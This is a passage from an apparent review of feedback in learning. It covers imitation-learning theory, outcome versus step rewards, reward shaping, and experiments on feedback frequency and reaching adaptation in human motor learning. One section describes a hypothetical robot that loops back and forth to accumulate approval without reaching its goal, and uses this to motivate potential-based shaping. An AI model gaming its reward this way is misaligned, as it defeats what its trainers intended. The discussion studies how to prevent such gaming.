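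So corrections help only if the task allows recovery. The learner must also be able to fit the trainer's answers in all the unusual situations it reaches, which may be harder than fitting the demonstrations. The number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly with u × T, and the trainer must be available throughout. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents.

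### When copying is enough

The εT² limit takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues asked how well a learner can do with n demonstrations. They assume that the trainer always acts the same way in the same situation, that one of the learner's candidate policies matches the trainer exactly, and that the learner uses the same rule at every step. The learner chooses the candidate policy that makes the trainer's actions most probable. Under these conditions, its performance falls short of the trainer's by at most on the order of T × log(number of candidate policies) / n. This limit grows linearly with T, and corrections cannot improve on it without further assumptions.

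The proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the trainer's behaviour at any point in the attempt, instead of adding up errors step by step. This helps in the two-lane corridor because a robot that always followed "stay in your current lane" would never enter the right lane, and so would not need to know how to leave it.

The quadratic growth returns if the learner needs a separate rule for every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already shown that, in the worst case, asking the trainer questions doesn't remove it. Quadratic growth can also return when the trainer's behaviour involves chance.

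More recent work has looked for cases where feedback on the learner's own attempts does make a difference, such as when the learner is too simple to copy the trainer. Viano and colleagues prove that such a learner can still match the trainer's results if it can represent how valuable each action is and can ask what the trainer would do during its own attempts. With demonstrations alone, any method that guarantees this needs more data as the trainer's policy or the environment becomes more complex. In their simulations, their method did better than both copying and DAgger, especially when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the trainer's. Corrections alone were therefore not enough, and the learner also had to use them to estimate the value of each action. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of a task from 50 to 450 steps and likewise concluded that copying errors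 grow mainly because the learner cannot represent the trainer's policy, rather than because it has seen too few demonstrations.

According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), when a trainer makes errors, the number of demonstrations a learner needs to work out what the trainer intends can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while feedback on the learner's own attempts keeps the growth polynomial. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, note that the polynomial guarantee requires the learner to know how the errors arise.

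Copying is also riskier when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the attempt. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors grow more slowly when actions are discrete, and concludes that a better method of fitting the same demonstrations cannot prevent the exponential growth.

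Detailed feedback on the learner's own attempts can mislead too. Di and colleagues analyse a language model that learns from several teachers, each of which rates every token of the model's answers. A single teacher that assigns a correct answer very low probability can suppress it, even if an expert teacher favours it. With long answers, the model can also learn to prefer a wrong opening while still ranking complete answers as the expert does.

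### Recovering step rewards from totals

The noise in policy gradients also depends on how the learner uses the scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts and a total score for each. The learner estimates a reward for every situation and action so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its recorded total. It then uses these estimates to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any method that learns from step rewards.

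Suppose the delivery robot enters a hallway by the east or west door and leaves it by the north or south corridor. The recorded totals are 2 for west and north, 4 for west and south, and 3 for east and north. Taking the south corridor instead of the north adds 2, and taking the east door instead of the west adds 1. East and south should therefore score 5, although the robot has never tried that route. The robot can't tell from the totals how much of the 5 comes from the door, but it doesn't need to know that to choose the best route.

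This works if the recorded attempts cover the individual choices well enough. For every situation and action, Jia and colleagues divide how often a new policy would reach that situation and take that action by how often the recorded attempts did. They assume that the largest of these ratios, C, is not too big. Suppose each recorded attempt consists of 50 random choices between two actions, and earlier choices do not affect which situations come later. A policy that always makes the same 50 choices takes each action twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so C is 2. But its complete sequence of choices would appear only once in about 10¹⁵ recorded attempts. Many researchers had assumed that learning from totals required coverage of whole sequences, which would make it impractical in this example.

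With n recorded attempts, the error in the predicted total for a new policy is at most on the order of

T^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The error grows with the length of the task, but only polynomially.

The hard part of the proof is ruling out errors that cancel. A learner might overrate a door by 3 and underrate a corridor by 3, which would give the right total for that route but the wrong total for others. The hallway makes such cancelling difficult. If the learner overrated the east door but not the west one, no single error in the value of the north corridor could correct the totals for both routes. So in a situation that the recorded attempts reach often, the error accumulated beforehand must be nearly the same whichever way the robot got there. The same applies to the error accumulated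 afterwards, whichever way the robot continues.

Situations where this fails must be rare in the recorded attempts, and a new policy can reach them at most C times as often. For the other situations, the proof goes step by step through the attempt to show that the errors along the new policy's path also have a small sum.

A similar guarantee holds for comparisons of whole attempts, but its limit on the error is multiplied by e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward for an attempt, in Bradley–Terry units. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 400 when V is 3. If one attempt is far better than another, nearly every trainer will prefer it, so their choices are weak evidence of how much better it is.

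Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms, not from a shortage of information in the scores. Their argument relies on different attempts passing through the same situations. In the usual token-by-token description of a language model, a situation is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual choices then amounts to covering whole answers. The theorem is therefore reassuring for language models only if many different texts can count as the same situation.

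### Where totals fall short

Even where the equivalence holds, polynomial factors can greatly increase the number of attempts needed. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate that this number grows as T⁴ with total scores, where T is the number of steps, whereas the known lower limit with step rewards grows as T³. If a method can reach that lower limit, a 50-step task may need around 50 times as many attempts with total scores. Their hardest example is a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in how situations follow one another, so the extra attempts are needed entirely because many rewards are compressed into one number. With comparisons, the number of attempts grows with task length at the same rate as with total scores, apart from constants that depend on how trainers choose.

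The equivalence fails completely for some tasks in which every step has to succeed. Suppose exactly one of two actions is right at each of 50 steps, and an attempt passes only if all 50 are right. If the recorded attempts used random actions, about one in 10¹⁵ will have passed, and a learner can infer almost nothing from the failures. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need on the order of 2ᵀ attempts, even with good coverage of individual choices. With correct step labels, one attempt would be enough, because a wrong action leaves only one alternative. The problem is much less severe for a learner that is already competent, since one that gets each step right 98% of the time would pass 36% of its attempts.

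Learners that choose their own attempts face similar limits. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that total scores are almost as good as step rewards if a single set of attempts could cover everything the candidate policies might do. Learning from total scores then takes roughly T times as many attempts. But they also construct a two-step task with d unknown reward weights, where the number of attempts needed grows as d² with step rewards and exponentially with d when only the total is available. A total score may therefore be inadequate even when attempts are short. The learning method also matters, because a learner that fits a reward model before it starts exploring can get stuck where its attempts reveal nothing new.

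*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines learning to check someone else's reasoning. It proves that, for chains of n steps that meet a condition it calls chain non-redundancy, marks for the final result can require about n/log n times as many examples as step labels. For 20-step chains it measured a ratio of 6.7, which is compatible with both the n/log n ratio and Jia and colleagues' polynomial limit.

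Feedback on results can still teach a checker about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the result depends closely on whether each step is correct, the written reasoning of a checker that predicts results accurately must contain information about the steps. It need not contain this information if wrong steps often lead to the right result.

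### Approval that pays for going in circles

Step-level feedback can also fail when it consists of approval instead of corrections. Suppose the robot is 10 steps from a door, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the door earns 10. Stepping forward and back 25 times earns 12.5 and leaves the robot where it started. With no time limit, the robot can repeat this indefinitely and accumulate unlimited reward without reaching the door.

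Each approval is a sensible judgement of a single step, and a robot that cared only about the next approval would walk straight to the door. But a robot that adds up its approvals may walk in loops to collect more of them. Whether or not human trainers create such loops in practice, a designer can prevent them by restricting how the rewards relate to each other.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, gave the condition. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ must have the form

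F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a potential, which assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. When γ = 1, the robot's gains and losses around any loop add up to zero. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the door, a step toward the door earns +1 and a step away from it earns −1, so walking back and forth earns nothing overall.

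Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the first and last. If every attempt ends at the same potential, the extra reward shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

An advantage has the required form because, on average, the advantage of an action under a fixed policy equals the task's own reward plus the change in V, the value of the situation. V therefore serves as the potential. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of these advantages yields the best policy for the original task, whichever fixed policy the advantages come from.

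The same is not true of Q, the total return expected after an action, because adding up Q-values counts the same future reward again at every step. If the robot has a 90% chance of eventually delivering its parcel and each step has a Q-value of 0.9, the sum is 9 for a 10-step route and 45 for a 50-step detour. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which maximising the sum of Q-values loses at least a third of the highest possible reward.

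The robot can therefore safely add up a trainer's approval if the trainer judges each action accurately against a fixed standard. The theorem does not cover a trainer who praises less as the robot improves, because that trainer's standard changes.

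## Motor-skill experiments on the type, frequency and timing of feedback

In most of the theory so far, extra correct feedback helps a learner or, at worst, adds no information. According to the guidance hypothesis, it can harm people, because those who are told after every attempt how far they missed do not learn to judge their own movements. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) found little support for this hypothesis in the pooled results of their *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, although they describe it as a fundamental principle that textbooks teach.

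### Why practice scores can mislead

A typical experiment uses a movement whose result the learner cannot easily judge. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, had students move a slide along an 84 cm track, reversing direction twice, with a target time of 550 or 1,000 milliseconds. Nobody can time themselves to the millisecond, so the experimenters could control what the students knew about each result by announcing the time at once, later or not at all.

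Groups practice with different feedback schedules, then all take a retention test without feedback. Researchers often give one test about ten minutes after practice and another after a day or more. Because all groups take the test under the same conditions, a difference between them should reflect what they learned in practice.

Practice scores don't show how much a student has learned, because they also reflect the help the student is getting. A student who has just heard "70 milliseconds too slow" can speed up on the next trial without knowing what a 1,000-millisecond movement feels like. A group with less feedback may therefore score worse during practice even though it has learned as much or more. According to Schmidt and Shapiro, psychologists had recognised the distinction between practice performance and learning since at least the 1920s, but almost all experiments on feedback in motor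 learning had ignored it.

Testing without feedback makes most sense for skills that people will use without it. The US Army funded Schmidt and Shapiro's work, and soldiers often shoot in smoke or dust, where they cannot easily tell whether they have hit the target. A test without feedback would matter less for a skill that people always perform while watching a gauge.

### How less feedback came to look better

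Schmidt and Shapiro describe a 1962 experiment in which Lavery compared three feedback schedules for learning simple movements. One group got its result after every trial, a second (the summary group) got all its results together after a set of trials, and a third got both. The summary group did much worse than the others during practice. On later days, without feedback, it roughly kept its level, while the other two groups lost much of their accuracy. The third group had received all the information the summary group had, so a lack of information cannot explain why it did worse on those later days.

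Ho and Shea (1978) and Johnson and colleagues (1981) found a similar pattern when they varied how often people got feedback. Everyone was told their result ten times, some on ten consecutive trials and others on every tenth trial. People with less frequent feedback were less accurate in practice and more accurate on a later day. But they also practised ten times as much, which could explain the result just as well.

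Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter drew such findings together in a 1984 review that proposed the guidance hypothesis. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, break the hypothesis into three assumptions. The first is that learners who get frequent feedback rely on it and neglect what they see and feel. The second is that trials without feedback make them use that information. The third is that frequent feedback leads people to correct errors too small to matter, which makes their movements more variable.

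The hypothesis implies that there is a best amount of feedback, since people who get too little have nothing to guide them. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) looked for it by giving people summaries after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 trials. People who got longer summaries generally did worse in practice but made smaller errors on a delayed retention test, so even 15 trials was apparently not too long.

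Schmidt and Shapiro give figures for an experiment with the same four schedules, in which 72 students each made 140 practice movements. They measured bias, meaning how far a student's average time was from the target. During practice it was 22, 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds, in order of summary length. Ten minutes later, the groups did not differ reliably. Two days later, bias was about 26 milliseconds after 15-trial summaries and about 51 milliseconds after feedback on every trial. (One sentence in their report swaps these two figures, but the rest of the analysis makes the direction clear.)

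The groups hardly differed in consistency. Two days after practice, students' times varied by 21 to 24 milliseconds around their own averages, whatever their feedback schedule. Schmidt and Shapiro note that researchers usually consider consistency the more important sign of skill because it takes a lot of practice, whereas a trial or two with feedback may be enough to remove a bias. Students who practised without long summaries may therefore catch up easily with those who had them.

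Reducing the frequency of feedback had less consistent effects. In another of Schmidt and Shapiro's experiments, two groups each made 102 practice movements, one with feedback after every trial and the other with feedback after every third. The groups did not differ significantly on either retention test. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people learn a harder task, moving a lever in a particular pattern. In their 2007 meta-analysis, *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer calculate an advantage of 0.67 standard deviations for feedback on half the trials over feedback on all of them. They also count Winstein and Schmidt's first experiment among those in which feedback on every trial did no harm.

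The hypothesis should apply most strongly to help that learners can hardly ignore. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994), people practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, given frequently or on a schedule that faded during practice. Frequent physical guidance led to the poorest retention, and frequent help of either kind led to the lowest accuracy in a transfer test.

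Physical guidance is more like a demonstration the learner feels than a correction. Someone whose arm is guided to the target every time gets no practice in noticing or correcting a miss. An imitation learner that has only seen a trainer drive perfectly in the left lane has the same problem.

### Learning to notice one's own errors

People can hear and feel their own movements, but they have to learn how those sensations relate to the result. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that they learn this by guessing how they did and then checking the guess against the feedback. On this account, people who are shown the result at once have no reason to guess, so when feedback later stops, they drift away from the target without noticing. In the summary experiment, students who had practised with 15-trial summaries became more accurate during the delayed test, while those who had received feedback after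 every trial or every five trials became less accurate. This difference in trend fell just short of significance (p = .08).

A more direct test is to ask people to estimate their own errors. Hogan and Yanowitz (1978) found that people who did this during practice stayed almost as accurate once feedback stopped, whereas others got worse. But the estimators also kept estimating during the test, which may have produced the benefit. Schmidt and Shapiro separated the effects of estimating during practice and during the test by having half of each practice group estimate during the test. In their first experiment, estimating in practice reduced bias two days later, but only among men. In the second, which used a faster movement, bias did not differ significantly (45 milliseconds with estimation and 49 without).

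Their third experiment tried to prevent guessing. One group of 26 students saw their result on a timer as soon as they finished, a second group of 26 waited eight seconds to see it, and a third group of 26 also waited but estimated their error first. The students with instant results improved fastest early in practice. Two days later, their times were the most variable, at 167 milliseconds, compared with 142 for those who had only waited and 103 for those who had estimated. Swinnen, Schmidt, Shapiro and Nicholson stated the same conclusion in the title of their 1990 paper, that instantaneous knowledge of results degrades learning.

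So delaying feedback by a few seconds may help even when its content and frequency stay the same. The evidence that guessing explains this benefit is weaker, because asking people to guess had mixed effects.

The hypothesis's third assumption is that learners overcorrect. Suppose a student's times vary randomly by 20 milliseconds around the time they aim for. If they shift their aim by the full error after each trial, the random error from one trial carries over into the next, and the variation rises by a factor of √2, to 28 milliseconds. If they instead shift their aim by the average error over 15 trials, the variation rises only to about 21 milliseconds.

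People in these experiments showed little sign that more frequent feedback made their performance more variable. During practice in the summary experiment, variation was 31 milliseconds with feedback on every trial and 26 to 29 milliseconds with longer summaries, but the difference was not significant. Fujii and colleagues also found no significant difference in variability between people who got feedback on every trial and those who got it on every other trial.

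### Feedback about results and about movements

Knowledge of results can be much more informative than a score out of ten. A student aiming for 1,000 milliseconds who hears "1,070" knows the size and direction of the error and has only one thing to change. In the terms used earlier, such feedback is close to a relative correction.

When a task involves several joints, many different movements can produce the same result. Fujii and colleagues give the example of stroke patients reaching for a cup. Some straighten the arm, while others bend the whole trunk forward, which may eventually cause pain and stiff joints. Both get the cup, so knowledge of results cannot distinguish the movement the therapist wants from the one they want to prevent. To tell the two apart, the patient needs knowledge of performance, such as whether the elbow was straight enough.

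Learners sometimes need guidance as well as information about their movement. In 1992, Kernodle and Carlton published an experiment in which people practised throwing with their non-dominant arm. Watching video replays helped little more than knowing the result. People improved more when a trainer also told them what to watch for or what to change next time. A novice may see the whole throw without knowing which part was wrong.

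Video replays can even hinder learning. Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski (2013), in *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, cite another throwing experiment, in which one group received verbal corrections and the other received the same kind of corrections plus video. On the retention test, judges rated the throwing form of the verbal-only group more highly.

A trainer can also limit feedback to errors outside an acceptable range, known as a bandwidth. The learner can then take silence to mean "close enough", so every attempt still provides some information. Marschall and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995) in which 60 people practised 100 golf putts. One group got feedback on every putt, and another only when the ball missed the target distance by more than 10%. Two more groups practised with a range that widened or narrowed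 over time. The group that got feedback on every putt performed best during practice, but the group with the fixed 10% range performed best on both retention tests.

Sadowski and colleagues tried a similar approach with 30 boys of about 11 who were learning a backward somersault. Each boy made 640 attempts over 16 weeks. The coach corrected every error for half of the boys, but for the others corrected only errors in elements that experienced coaches had identified as key, such as body position at take-off. The second group received about 5.5 corrections per session instead of 7.9. They scored 6 percentage points higher than the first group a day after training ended and 7 points higher after a week.

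Every comment included a correction, so both groups knew how to fix the errors the coach mentioned. The advantage may have come from fewer comments or from better priorities. The differences exceeded three standard deviations. That is extraordinarily large for this kind of research, so they need replication before a coach relies on them.

### Feedback while the movement is under way

Feedback during a movement lets people correct it before it ends. In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) asked people to grip a cylinder with a force of 100, then 400, then 250 grams, for ten seconds each. One group of 14 saw their force on a screen next to the target line as they gripped. Another 14 saw both lines only afterwards. Everyone practised 12 times, with 30 seconds of feedback per attempt.

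The group with live feedback was much more accurate during practice. A week later, without feedback, its average error was 11.0, compared with 6.7 for people who had seen their results afterwards. The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal. However, neither group had improved significantly since before practice, so the experiment is better evidence that live feedback inflated people's accuracy during practice than that delayed feedback taught them much.

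A third group of 14 people chose before each attempt whether to see feedback during it or afterwards, and had an average error of 5.2 a week later. They chose live feedback on 61% of attempts in the first block of practice and 29% in the last. In a second experiment, Akizuki and colleagues paired each of 17 people who chose their own schedule with a partner who had to follow the same schedule. The retention error was 4.9 for those who chose and 8.6 for their partners. Since both groups had the same schedules, the timing of feedback alone cannot explain the difference.

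Live feedback does better in other tasks. Akizuki and colleagues cite benefits for people learning on a realistic rowing simulator, for less skilled people practising shifts of body weight, and for older adults in a grip task. They suggest live feedback reduces mental effort and makes a difficult task's structure easier to understand. Their own task relied heavily on vision, so people may have been especially likely to follow the screen instead of attending to how hard they were gripping.

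### Tasks where more feedback helped

The guidance hypothesis is compatible with these exceptions if the best amount of feedback depends on the task and the learner. Someone who already understands a movement can use trials without feedback to refine it, but a beginner learning a complex movement may repeat the same errors in those trials.

Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, tested feedback frequency with 27 people on a ski simulator. Experts on the machine begin to apply force relatively late in each swing. During two days of practice, one group received live feedback about this timing on every trial, another on half the trials, and a third not at all. On the third day, when no one received feedback, the every-trial group applied force later than the no-feedback group, and the half-feedback group was in between. This fits the idea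 that more frequent feedback is better for complex skills, but it does not establish that feedback on every trial is better than on half.

Fujii and colleagues compared feedback on every trial with feedback on every other trial. Twenty people wore eye masks and learned an unfamiliar way of reaching, somewhat like a hook punch. A tone grew louder as their elbow and shoulder angles moved away from the target pattern. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice trials, and ten heard it on every other trial. In tests without the tone, immediately after practice and the next day, the people who had heard it on every trial came closer to the target pattern.

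Fujii and colleagues' main explanation is task complexity, but they also consider the type of signal. In earlier experiments, people who learned with visual feedback got worse when it stopped, while people who learned with sounds kept their skill. Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, describe brain-imaging results consistent with this. People who practised with visual feedback showed increased activity in specific sensory areas, and traces of it remained after the feedback stopped, while people who practised with sound did not become dependent in this way.

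Complexity alone cannot explain the pattern, however. A somersault is more complex than a lever movement, yet Sadowski and colleagues found that fewer corrections worked better. Less feedback also worked better in a much larger study, *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 232 beginners each practised a vault 30 times. The feedback, a slow-motion replay with two spoken cues about technique, was available after every attempt or after only two in ten, and either the instructor or the learner decided when to use it. Two judges scored the attempts out of ten without knowing their condition or order.

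| Feedback schedule | End of practice | 48 hours later | Higher vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor, every attempt | 7.14 | 7.15 | 7.12 |
| Instructor, two in ten | 7.26 | 7.34 | 7.24 |
| Learner's choice, any attempt | 7.30 | 7.43 | 7.45 |
| Learner's choice, two in ten | 7.50 | 8.32 | 7.76 |

The guidance hypothesis predicts that people given frequent feedback will do better during practice and worse later. Here, the groups with less feedback were already ahead at the end of practice. When the instructor controlled the feedback, their lead hardly changed: it was 0.12 points during practice, 0.20 after two days and 0.13 on the higher vault. Less feedback from an instructor was therefore at least as good as more, but the results do not suggest that people had come to depend on frequent feedback.

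The best result came from learners who could choose two replays in every ten attempts. Their scores rose by 0.8 points over two days without feedback, which the guidance hypothesis does not explain. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to motivation and to better monitoring of one's own performance, but their questionnaire measures of the two correlated at 0.97, so the data cannot separate them. The learners who chose also got feedback at different moments from those who didn't, and the study had no matched partners to control for this. The title of a 2022 meta-analysis by McKay, Yantha and colleagues describes research on learner-controlled practice as underpowered, biased and lacking evidential value.

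Feedback frequency may also affect parts of a skill differently. Earlier experiments had suggested that less feedback helps people learn the pattern of a movement but makes them worse at scaling it, such as to a particular speed. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* therefore gave separate feedback on a movement's rhythm and its total duration. People who got rhythm feedback on only half the trials did better on later tests. If such effects are real, a single overall error score could hide a gain in one part of a skill and a loss in another.

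### What the pooled experiments show

Individual experiments disagree, so their combined results matter. Marschall and colleagues pooled 40 studies. A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found 74 eligible articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, even with missing data requested from researchers and measurements taken from published graphs. McKay and colleagues analysed 61 papers with 75 comparisons. The three analyses draw on the same literature, so they do not independently confirm each other. Effects in the table are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour reduced feedback.

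| Analysis | People or studies | Test soon after practice | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marschall and colleagues | 40 studies | 0.15, not significant | 0.22, significant |
| *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* | 1,145 people | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| McKay and colleagues | 2,228 people | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The guidance hypothesis predicts that reduced feedback will look worse at first and better later. In the preregistered analysis, the change from 0.06 to 0.21 was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = .47). McKay and colleagues also found no significant change between practice and delayed retention. They emphasise that the data leave a lot of uncertainty, so reduced feedback could still be modestly helpful or modestly harmful.

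Marschall and colleagues' significant result is fragile. Adding three studies with no effect would bring the effect below 0.2, the level they count as weak, and such studies probably exist. They had to exclude 44 studies that reported too few statistics. Among the included studies with a delayed test, 15 supported the hypothesis and 10 did not. Among the excluded ones, 4 did and 19 did not. Researchers apparently reported their numbers more fully when the results were favourable. One well-known paper from 1989 reported 23 results, of which six were significant and only one supported the predicted reversal, yet its discussion treated that one as general support.

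Most experiments were also far too small. If the true effect is 0.21, a comparison between two groups of 15 has less than a 10% chance of detecting it. The observed effect would have to be about 0.75 to reach significance, more than three times the true size. An 80% chance of detection would require about 360 people per group. Published results that reach significance are therefore likely to exaggerate the benefit, even if nobody did anything wrong.

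Marco-Ahulló and colleagues planned for an effect of 1.3 standard deviations and recruited 60 people for a balance experiment, in which they tried to keep a seesaw level. Four groups received live feedback on none, a third, two thirds or all of their 12 practice trials. Only the two-thirds group improved significantly and kept the improvement the next day, and the researchers concluded that this supports the guidance hypothesis. But the groups did not differ significantly from each other at any test. One group's improvement can reach statistical significance while another's narrowly misses it, even if there is no real difference between them.

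*Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020) tested a similar number of people but reached the opposite conclusion. Its 56 participants putted golf balls without seeing where they stopped. Half received the ball's exact coordinates after every putt. The other half received them after 50% of putts, with feedback becoming rarer over time. The results a day later were inconsistent with the guidance hypothesis.

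The main defence of the hypothesis is that pooling studies hides the conditions under which it holds. Marschall and colleagues found a reversal mainly in laboratory tasks and after more than 90 practice trials, but no consistent effect in sports skills. People who putt or throw can often judge the result themselves, so they may depend less on a trainer. The paper's abstract limits the reversal to learning how to scale a movement, but its results section contradicts this by reporting the reversal for learning the pattern. McKay and colleagues found that results varied a lot between studies, but none of the factors they tested significantly explained the variation. The studies were so small that the analysis could easily have missed a real factor, so it neither confirms nor rules out the defence.

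Even a reliable reversal could have another explanation. People who practise with reduced feedback have already performed the task many times without it, so the retention test resembles their practice, while it is a new situation for people who always had feedback. Marschall and colleagues prefer this explanation because the advantage of reduced feedback shrank between the early and late tests in most of the subgroups where they found a reversal, and a lasting failure to develop a sense of error should not fade so quickly.

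The general warning against frequent feedback therefore lacks good support. In the pooled results, skipping feedback on some attempts did not make people significantly less accurate on later tests. Marschall and colleagues call this an "exoneration", meaning that trainers do not need to comment every time. But the same analysis found that people with reduced feedback were slightly less consistent soon after practice, and in Fujii and colleagues' reaching task they were also less accurate, even the next day. The analyses combined studies of how often people received feedback, so they do not show whether live feedback, instant results or physical guidance create dependence. The evidence on those effects is limited to a few small experiments, and live feedback has helped in some tasks and harmed in others. Good scores during practice still need checking against a later test, especially when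 people have had help throughout.

### When the learner already knows the goal

In most of these experiments, the trainer states the goal before practice begins. A student who takes 1,050 milliseconds two days later still understands the instruction to take 1,000, and would agree that it was an error if they knew their time. In contrast, the delivery robot that learned to drive on the left instead of keeping clear of people could execute its policy perfectly and still not do what the trainer wanted. Motor-skill experiments therefore provide evidence about whether behaviour lasts after training, but very little about how well feedback rules out wrong interpretations of the trainer's intent.

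These experiments also rarely vary granularity itself. A summary of 15 trials lists 15 separate results, so each result still refers to one attempt and only arrives later. None of the experiments above asked a trainer to say which of two attempts was better. Their explanation of dependence on feedback, that learners neglect the sense of their own limbs, also can't carry over directly to other learners. A language model may do worse once written feedback stops too, but not for that reason, because it has no such sense.

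Fujii and colleagues' reaching task comes closest to conveying intent. Its participants seem to have discovered the target movement largely through the tone, so those who heard it half as often knew less about both what the researchers wanted and their own errors. Unsurprisingly, more feedback helped them. The spoken cues in the vaulting study also conveyed something about what counted as good technique, but those learners had seen a demonstration too, and two cues in ten attempts were enough. Reaching experiments can go further by hiding the direction of the error, so people must work out what they should have done from success or failure alone.

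## Reaching experiments that separate error direction from success

In these experiments, a person reaches for a target without seeing their own hand. A cursor on the screen represents the hand, but the experimenter secretly shifts its path, for example a few degrees to the left, so the person has to learn to reach further right to hit the target. The experimenter can either show the cursor, which reveals the direction and size of each miss, or hide it and report only whether the reach hit.

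Seeing the direction of a miss is close to a relative correction, while hearing "hit" or "miss" is a pass/fail score. Because a reach is both a single action and a whole attempt, both signals refer to the same behaviour. These experiments can therefore vary what the feedback contains while keeping its granularity the same.

Researchers distinguish two ways of learning from such feedback. In error-based learning, people respond to the gap between where they expected to see their hand and where they saw it. In reward-based learning, they respond to the gap between the success they expected and the success they got.

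### Learning the same reach in two ways

In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, Izawa and Shadmehr (2011) asked whether the two kinds of learning have different effects. In their first experiment, 14 people held the handle of a robotic arm and made quick reaches through a target 10 cm away. Seven saw the cursor throughout each reach, and the other seven never saw it. In both groups, hitting the target made it explode and earned a point. The shift grew by one degree every 40 reaches, up to eight degrees.

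These small steps help people learn from hits alone. The target was six degrees wide, so someone who had been aiming at its centre could still hit it after a one-degree shift. But reaches that strayed to the right now succeeded more often than those that strayed to the left, which gave the person a reason to move their aim.

By the end, people who saw the cursor had changed their reach by an average of 7.63 degrees, compared with 7.49 degrees for people who learned only from hits and misses. The difference was not significant, but the hit-or-miss group's reaches varied more.

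The groups differed in where they thought their hand was. Before and after training, participants pointed with their left hand to where their right hand had crossed the target area on the previous reach. After training, the live-cursor group's estimates had moved 8.8 degrees to the left of the hand's real position, roughly to where the cursor would have been. The hit-or-miss group's estimates did not change significantly.

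In a second experiment, 27 people trained on a target straight ahead and then reached without feedback for targets up to 30 degrees to either side. Those who had seen the cursor applied what they had learned more broadly, while those who had learned from success applied it mainly near the trained target.

A live cursor provides much more information than a hit or miss, so Izawa and Shadmehr also tested an intermediate condition, in which eleven people saw the cursor for only a fifth of a second as their hand passed the target. They adapted about as much as the other groups, and their sense of hand position shifted by an intermediate amount. Their generalisation also appeared intermediate but did not differ significantly from that of either other group. Within this group, people whose sense of hand position shifted more also tended to generalise more broadly.

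To explain these results, Izawa and Shadmehr modelled each reach as the sum of two learned parts and some random search. One part is the person's estimate of how far the cursor is shifted, which they update when the cursor appears somewhere unexpected. The other is a change of aim, which they update when they succeed more or less often than expected. People update their estimate of the shift less when they see the cursor less clearly.

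In the fitted model, error accounted for 7.82 degrees of the live-cursor group's change and success for 0.26, compared with 4.53 and 3.33 for the endpoint group. People who saw the live cursor hit the target on more than 95% of reaches, so their successes rarely surprised them. For the hit-or-miss group, the researchers set the error-based part to zero in advance, so the model provides no evidence that success alone leaves the sense of hand position unchanged. That evidence comes from the pointing test, which had seven people per group.

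### Generalising, remembering and switching

A later experiment found the opposite pattern of generalisation, which matters because narrow generalisation would be a serious weakness of success feedback. Ikegami, Flanagan and Wolpert (2022), in *Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback*, altered distance instead of direction. They gradually made the cursor travel a third further than the hand, so that 30 people had to learn to reach 7.5 cm instead of 10 cm. The hit-or-miss group generalised most to other directions and the live-cursor group least. The researchers suggest that people who learned from success may have adopted a deliberate rule, such as "aim short", which they could partly apply in any direction. Reach distances again varied most in the hit-or-miss group (0.95 cm), followed by the endpoint group (0.60 cm) and the live-cursor group (0.40 cm).

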